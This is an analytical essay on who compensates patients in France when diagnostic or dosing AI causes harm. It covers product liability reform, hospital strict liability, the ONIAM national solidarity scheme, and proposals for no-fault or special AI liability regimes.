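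The Élysée's *Compte rendu du Conseil des ministres du 25 novembre 2026* records that the government presented a broad bill that day to adapt French law to European rules on the economy, consumers, health and other subjects. An earlier bill of the same type was still not law on 3 December, according to actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l'avenir incertain*. Whichever bill carries the product liability reform, France looks almost certain to miss the deadline.

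The rules that apply depend on when the product was marketed, not when the injury occurred. Legal 500's *France Product Liability* explains that the 1985 directive and the French law based on it still govern products marketed before 9 December 2026. The new regime covers products marketed from that date according to the Paris Bar, or from the day after according to the Parlement européen's *Responsabilité du fait des produits défectueux* (2024). A scan in 2028 may therefore fall under the old rules if the hospital bought the software for it in 2025. A major update might count as a new product, but a minor correction should not.

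Until France transposes the directive, a patient cannot rely on it directly against a private manufacturer. French judges must still interpret the Civil Code in line with it as far as the wording allows. They can probably treat software as a "movable" and consider its ability to learn. But the defence for defects that arise after sale is worded too clearly for judges to interpret it differently, so the delay most disadvantages patients harmed by software that deteriorates after sale.

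### Doctors and hospitals with defective equipment

A patient in a public hospital may not need to sue the manufacturer. In the *Marzouk* ruling of 2003, which concerned a ventilator, the Conseil d'État held a public hospital strictly liable for the failure of equipment it used. Lantero (2021), in *La responsabilité du fait des produits de santé défectueux*, explains the advantages for the patient, who already knows which hospital to sue and has ten years to claim from when the injury stabilises. A claim against a manufacturer expires ten years after the product went into circulation, even if the injury came late. The 2024 directive extends this to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

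In December 2011, the EU Court of Justice allowed France to keep its rule of strict hospital liability, as long as the producer could also be sued. The case, C-495/10, arose after a heated mattress in Besançon severely burned a young patient. The Court held that a hospital using equipment to provide care is a service provider, while the 1985 directive covered only producers and suppliers. Lantero notes that this reasoning let the Court avoid the harder question of whether the directive would otherwise have allowed the French rule. The same reasoning should protect the rule under the new directive, at least where the hospital did not develop the software itself.

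The civil courts took the opposite approach in 2012, when the Cour de cassation abandoned its own strict liability for defective prostheses and required proof of the doctor's fault. It considered that liability without fault for unsafe products fell under the European regime. According to Gouache's *The liability regime for defective products*, that regime prevents states from keeping a competing system also based on a product's lack of safety. Lantero finds the decision legally orthodox but less favourable to victims, and adds that strict liability discourages hospitals from saving money on poor equipment. Under current case law, a self-employed radiologist who carefully uses defective software therefore owes the patient no compensation.

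Beroujon reaches the opposite result through contract law. A contract binds only its parties, and the patient has no contract with the software supplier, so he concludes that the doctor must be liable to the patient for a defect in the AI. This would suit patients in private clinics but is hard to reconcile with the Cour de cassation's position. Article 1245 also lets the victim sue the producer without a contract, so the lack of one is no reason to make the doctor liable.

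### Recovering the money

A hospital that compensates the patient can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Conseil d'État set out the options in 2021, in a case about inflatable trousers that a hospital in Tours had used to prevent complications after surgery. The trousers failed and injured the patient. The hospital's insurer paid 19,000 euros and then lost its claim against the supplier, but the ruling still confirmed that a hospital has its own right to sue under product liability law. Lantero explains that a hospital that bought the equipment directly from the manufacturer can also sue for breach of contract or hidden defects.

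For medical AI, the purchase contract could matter as much as the Civil Code. A hospital can prove a breach more easily if it negotiated guaranteed detection rates and access to the software's records than if it accepted the supplier's standard terms. A private radiologist's insurer can also seek a contribution from the manufacturer, but must prove that the software was defective.

The 2024 directive also lets a manufacturer that has paid compensation recover from others who are liable for the same damage. It cannot recover from a small software company that supplied a defective component if the manufacturer waived that right by contract. The patient can still sue the small company.

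### Where nobody is liable

Duffourc and Gerke looked for cases in which neither the manufacturer nor the health professional would have to pay, even under the two directives proposed in 2022. In one, opaque software predicts where a patient's cancer began, and the doctor relies on the answer without being able to check it. In the other, software reads X-rays on its own and reports a normal result, missing an abnormality. In both cases, the software is wrong even though it is CE-marked, works as designed and carries adequate warnings, and everyone has taken reasonable care.

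They find both situations remarkable because a patient could have sued a human who made the same mistake, though only if the human was at fault. The patient therefore loses most when software makes a mistake that any competent radiologist would have avoided. But the patient could then reasonably argue that the software did not offer the safety people may expect.

The final directive narrows these gaps. Duffourc and Gerke feared that courts would treat an opaque system's reasoning as outside the manufacturer's control, but under the preamble, manufacturers are now responsible for unexpected behaviour that their designs allow. But no presumption will help a claimant if the evidence shows that the program performed as well as anyone could expect.

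French law may close part of the remaining gap in public hospitals, depending on what counts as an equipment failure. The Conseil d'État developed its rule on such failures for ventilators and mattresses, which clearly either work or do not. If it treated every missed tumour as a software failure, public hospitals would pay for errors that nobody could have prevented, while a patient with the same scan in a private clinic would still have to prove a fault or a defect.

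## Compensation when neither fault nor defect is proved

In the 2024 slides, Morlet-Haïdara proposes no fund or other new scheme for patients who can prove neither a fault nor a defect. She seems to think the existing regimes will suffice once patients can prove their claims more easily. She says both European drafts would make proof easier, but the Commission has since withdrawn one of them, the AI Liability Directive. She also complains in her conclusion about the accumulation of regulations not written for AI, and says much still needs clarifying.

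Morlet-Haïdara leaves most questions about a compensation mechanism open. She does not say which AI injuries deserve compensation when nobody is liable, what the patient would have to prove, or whether a public payer could recover the money from the software company. The people who fund compensation now would continue to fund it. The only new levy she mentions is a tax on commercial dealings in health data, and she does not connect it with compensation.

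French authorities are not inclined to create a new regime either. *L'intelligence artificielle en santé. Entre droit dur et droit souple* reports that they consider existing domestic law usable, but it regards the liability question as unresolved. HAS and CNIL (2026) find no specific liability regime, whether the AI assists a professional, replaces one or makes up for missing care. For now, a patient with no one to sue has to rely on national solidarity.

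### The ONIAM route

Under article L. 1142-1, II of the Public Health Code, ONIAM pays for a medical accident through national solidarity only if no professional, establishment or manufacturer is liable for it. If a fault only deprived the patient of a chance of avoiding such an accident, the person at fault pays for the lost chance and ONIAM can pay the rest.

The harm must be directly attributable to an act of prevention, diagnosis or care, such as a bowel perforation caused by an examination. A treatment's failure to cure the patient is not enough on its own.

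The consequences must also be abnormal, given the patient's health and its likely course. In December 2014 the Conseil d'État set out a two-part test, which the Cour de cassation later adopted. Consequences are abnormal if the medical act left the patient notably worse off than the illness probably would have without it. Otherwise, they can still be abnormal if the complication was unlikely, and judges have accepted risks of a few per cent as unlikely enough.

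Finally, the injury must be serious. Death qualifies, and so does any one of the following:

- permanent impairment above 24%;
- at least six months off work, either consecutively or within a year;
- the loss of at least half of normal functioning for the same length of time;
- in exceptional cases, permanent inability to do one's previous job, or particularly serious disruption to daily life.

This threshold excludes many people. ONIAM's director, Sébastien Leloup, gave deputies figures on Essure, a sterilisation implant, at an October 2023 hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires sociales* (2023). Of 58 women who had applied to the regional commissions, 25 had their claims declined at the outset, which presiding judges can do when an injury is not serious enough. The commissions rejected 19 more on the merits and supported six, and eight were still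 pending.

A patient starts by applying to the regional commission, which appoints medical experts at no charge. The commission has six months to give its opinion, but Leloup said the experts' report alone takes five months on average. He admitted the delays are too long. If the commission finds that nobody is liable and that the accident meets the conditions, ONIAM has four months to make an offer. Once patients accept an offer, they can no longer sue for the same harm. A patient who finds the offer too low, or whose application fails, can take ONIAM to court.

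Leloup put the average offer for a medical accident at 147,000 euros and said that victims accept 95% of ONIAM's offers. A seriously injured person may prefer a modest sum now to a larger one in several years, so the high acceptance rate does not prove that the offers are generous. Deputies at the hearing cited a Senate report that found ONIAM's offers 30 to 40% below court awards for victims of Dépakine, an epilepsy drug that harmed children exposed to it in the womb.

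If the commission finds a hospital or manufacturer liable but its insurer refuses to make an offer, the patient can also ask ONIAM to pay instead. Leloup said that ONIAM usually follows the commission's opinion. After paying, ONIAM pursues the insurer and asks the court for an additional 15% penalty. This option could matter a great deal in AI cases, where a hospital and a software company may each blame the other, because the patient can receive the money before they resolve their dispute.

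### The overdose and the missed tumour

The overdose case meets the first two conditions fairly easily. Giving the dose is an act of care, it injured the patient directly, and the injury is probably much worse than the untreated illness would have been. It is harder to show that nobody is liable, because software that calculates the wrong dose is usually defective. ONIAM could have to compensate the patient if, for example, the hospital had done nothing wrong and the manufacturer proved that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Even then, a patient with 15% permanent impairment and four months off work would normally get nothing.

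The missed tumour probably does not qualify. The patient could point out that the article expressly mentions diagnosis, and that reporting a scan as normal is an act of diagnosis, but the damage came from the cancer, which the scan did not cause. The test for abnormal consequences would also be hard to meet, because it compares the patient's condition with what would have happened without the medical act, and the tumour would have grown in the same way without the scan.

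A court could compare the patient with someone whose radiologist had found the tumour. That is the right comparison in a fault claim, because the patient was entitled to careful medical care. In a claim against ONIAM, the same comparison would come close to making public money cover every seriously harmful late diagnosis, which goes well beyond compensating accidents.

The opposite mistake, a false alarm, is much more likely to lead to compensation. Suppose the software marks a harmless spot as cancer, further tests seem to confirm it, and a surgeon removes part of a healthy lung. The operation injured the patient, who would have been fine without it. If the injury is serious enough and nobody is liable, ONIAM should pay. The public scheme therefore protects patients better against false alarms by software than against missed disease, even though missed disease may well kill more people.

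At the 2023 hearing, the deputy Isabelle Valentin asked how compensation for medical accidents might change if machines took over from people. Leloup did not answer her question, despite answering many others that morning.

### What road accidents could teach

French bodily-injury law has a more generous model for road accidents. Under the law of 5 July 1985, known as the Badinter law, victims do not have to prove that a driver was at fault, only that a motor vehicle was involved in the accident. Courts interpret involvement broadly, so a parked car or one that never touched the victim can count as involved.

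The driver or keeper of the vehicle cannot escape liability by blaming a third party or an unforeseeable event. Injured pedestrians, cyclists and passengers recover in full for their injuries even if they were careless, unless their own inexcusable fault was the only cause of the accident. Children under 16, people over 70 and severely disabled people recover in full even then, unless they deliberately sought the harm. Injured drivers have less protection, since their own fault can reduce or cancel their compensation. The vehicle's compulsory insurance pays, and the insurer must make an offer within eight months of the accident. A guarantee fund covers victims of uninsured or unidentified drivers.

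Morlet-Haïdara does not discuss this model in the slides. Copying it for medical AI would first require an equivalent of involvement. The simplest test would be whether AI processed the patient's data during the care. Hospital records could prove that, but the test would cover far too many cases, because a program that runs on every scan is "involved" in the care of every patient scanned, including those whom no diagnosis could have saved.

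A narrower rule could require the patient to show that the output was wrong, and then presume that the output influenced the decision. In the scan case, an expert could establish the error by identifying the tumour on the first images. The radiologist's insurer could rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that the radiologist had signed the report before opening the software's result.

Neither version determines how much harm the error caused. Even the Badinter law compensates victims only for injuries the accident caused. Most of those victims were reasonably healthy before a car hit them, whereas the patient in the scan case was already ill. An expert would still have to estimate what an earlier diagnosis would have changed, and the award would probably remain the 80,000 euros calculated for loss of chance.

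A scheme modelled on motor insurance would also have to define what is insured in place of the vehicle. A car has a number plate and normally one insurer, whereas a diagnostic program may combine several companies' components, run on distant servers and change with every update. European rules already give medical devices a unique identifier, which could serve as the number plate. It is less clear who should take out the policy. The hospital decides when to use the program, as a driver decides when to use a car, but the developer has more control over the model and its updates than any carmaker has over an old car. The insurer of whichever party the law chose would have to pay the patient first and settle the other party's share later.

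Compulsory insurance alone would add little. French law already requires private doctors, hospitals and manufacturers of medical devices to insure their liability for injuries to patients. Those policies pay only when the insured is liable, so they help patients when the defendant is bankrupt but not when they cannot prove liability. Road accident victims are better protected because the Badinter law combines insurance with a liability that drivers can hardly ever escape.

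### A special regime, or a machine that can be sued

At a health law conference summarised in Simon Associés' *Retour sur les Assises Juridiques de la santé* (2023), Timothy James argued that ordinary fault claims may become harder to win. As AI becomes more reliable, he said, doctors who fear being sued will tend to follow it, and victims will find it harder to contest its results or prove a technical fault. Patients could respond by challenging the choices that people still make, such as whether to use the system, how to configure and maintain it, and what to do with its results. This is good advice for a patient's lawyer, but it does not help when all of those choices were sensible.

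A special liability regime for AI could drop the requirement of fault. The European Parliament proposed one in October 2020, under which operators of high-risk AI would have been strictly liable for the harm it caused, with compulsory insurance and compensation for death or bodily injury capped at two million euros. The Commission did not adopt the idea. The law professor Alexandra Mendoza-Caminade observed that the Commission's 2022 proposals kept the existing division between fault-based and no-fault liability.

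Under the Parliament's version, the patient in the scan case could probably have claimed from the hospital without proving that anyone was careless or that the software was defective, but would still have needed to show that the AI caused the harm. A special regime also needs a definition of AI, and any definition will cover some patients and exclude others with identical injuries. For example, a patient would be covered if a program that learned from data calculated an overdose, but not if an old-fashioned calculator with a mistyped formula did the same.

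Amandine Cayol, of the Université Caen-Normandie, asks whether all this requires a revolution in tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs outside contracts. Cayol's *The Development of AI in the Health Field* reports that some people think increasingly "strong" AI would need its own liability regime, and that the law might even have to recognise AI as a person liable for its own acts. Simon Associés report that the answer given at the 2023 conference was that AI cannot be liable because it is not fully autonomous. That reason may weaken as systems become more autonomous.

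*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) raises more durable objections. A program owns nothing, so its developer or owner would have to insure it, and the patient could have claimed against that company's insurer anyway. It is also unclear what negligence by a program would mean. Comparing the program with a careful doctor makes little sense, because hospitals buy it knowing that it works differently. Comparing it with another program fails too, because two systems may each identify 97% of patients with a certain cancer but miss different people. A mistake that one avoids therefore does not show that the other performed below standard.

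Legal personality would therefore give the patient another defendant but no new source of money. Funding compensation doesn't seem to require a legal revolution, since France made insurers pay without proof of fault in 1985 and began using public money to compensate some medical accidents in 2002. The law has the tools to extend either system to AI, and doing so would be a political choice about cost.

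### The case for paying without fault

Holm and colleagues make the fullest argument for such an extension, though they discuss only AI that advises professionals and write mainly about countries where patients must prove negligence. They imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who has been told that an AI system beats the average specialist. She follows its advice, which is wrong and harms the patient. The hospital put her in a position where she was likely to make that mistake, and Holm and colleagues think it would be perverse to call the doctor negligent in most such cases.

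If AI makes fewer mistakes than doctors, fewer patients will be harmed, but those harmed by its mistakes will be less likely to receive compensation, because a doctor who follows a very accurate system has usually acted reasonably. Under a no-fault scheme, compensation would depend only on whether the outcome was unexpected and harmful, so nobody would need to find out why the software failed or why the doctor believed it.

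Their main example is New Zealand, which has run a public scheme for personal injuries since 1974. Patients there cannot sue for damages, but they can claim for an injury that was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of treatment, given their existing illness. The country required proof of medical error from 1992 but dropped that condition in 2005. The reforms made compensation easier to get and more expensive.

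Holm and colleagues suggest a fund for harm caused by AI, financed by the state, by developers and manufacturers, or by all of them. The fund could take over the patient's right to sue and recover its money where bad design caused the harm. They leave the details to whoever sets it up.

Their two questions are easier to answer for an overdose than for a missed tumour. If everyone knows that a program misses 5 tumours in 100, it is debatable whether a miss is "unexpected". A fund limited to AI would also have to decide whether the AI had made an error, which in the scan case means separating the software's error from the radiologist's. Disputes over who may use the fund would therefore require some of the investigation they hope to avoid.

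Cost is the usual reason why governments reject no-fault schemes. Suppose that a hospital group scans 100,000 chests a year, and that 1,000 of the scans show a visible tumour. Its radiologists and software together miss 30, each miss is worth 80,000 euros on average, and five patients can prove fault. The yearly bill is:

With proof of fault: 5 × 80,000 = 400,000 euros, or 4 euros a scan

Without proof of fault: 30 × 80,000 = 2,400,000 euros, or 24 euros a scan

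Now suppose that a second group has no software and misses 50 tumours, and that again five patients can prove fault. If the no-fault rule applies only to AI, this less safe group pays 400,000 euros while the safer one pays 2.4 million. These figures are invented, but a scheme that charged hospitals for using AI could discourage them from buying software that saves lives. Public money or a levy on developers would reduce this disincentive, although developers would presumably pass on much of the levy in their prices.

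Critics also argue that no-fault schemes weaken deterrence, since nobody has to answer for the harm. This objection is strong against New Zealand's system, which replaces lawsuits, but much weaker against a French scheme that pays only when nobody is liable, because there is little to deter when everyone took reasonable care and the product was as safe as people could expect. The French scheme's effect on deterrence would depend on whether the payer actually pursued those who were at fault.

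ONIAM's record of recovering money is mixed. Leloup told the Assemblée nationale that since he took over in 2017 the office had issued demands for 254 million euros to insurers and manufacturers, and that it had recovered more than 105 million since the start of 2018. He gave a net recovery rate of 85%, which apparently excludes the many demands being challenged in court. The drug company Sanofi had received 440 demands worth 43 million euros over Dépakine and had paid nothing. A large software company with good lawyers could fight an AI fund in the same way, and the public would bear the cost in the meantime.

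The hardest objection to an AI compensation fund is that it would treat similar patients unequally. Two patients could have the same kind of tumour, missed by equally careful radiologists, only one of whom used AI. The fund would compensate that radiologist's patient but not the other, although neither patient chose how the hospital would read the scan. Because compensation would depend on the use of AI, lawyers would soon search every file for evidence of it.

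One reply is that France already treats some victims differently. ONIAM has schemes for compulsory vaccinations and contaminated transfusions, among others, and its scheme for Covid-19 vaccination has no severity threshold. But the state has a particular reason to compensate people harmed by vaccines that it required or urged them to have, and it has not asked anyone to accept AI. Another reply is that opaque software deprives patients of proof they would otherwise have had. That is a better reason to help them with evidence, as the 2024 Product Liability Directive does, than to pay for errors that would have gone uncompensated if a person had made them.

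Holm and colleagues expect no-fault compensation for AI errors to cover a growing share of claims as AI spreads, and think it may eventually lead to a general no-fault system. If they are right, the inequality should shrink, because fewer patients would fall outside the fund. France could also skip the intermediate stage and let ONIAM compensate serious harm from any missed diagnosis, with or without AI. That would treat the two patients equally, but it would cost far more than an AI fund, and Morlet-Haïdara already worried in 2014 that public funds could not cover a much smaller extension.
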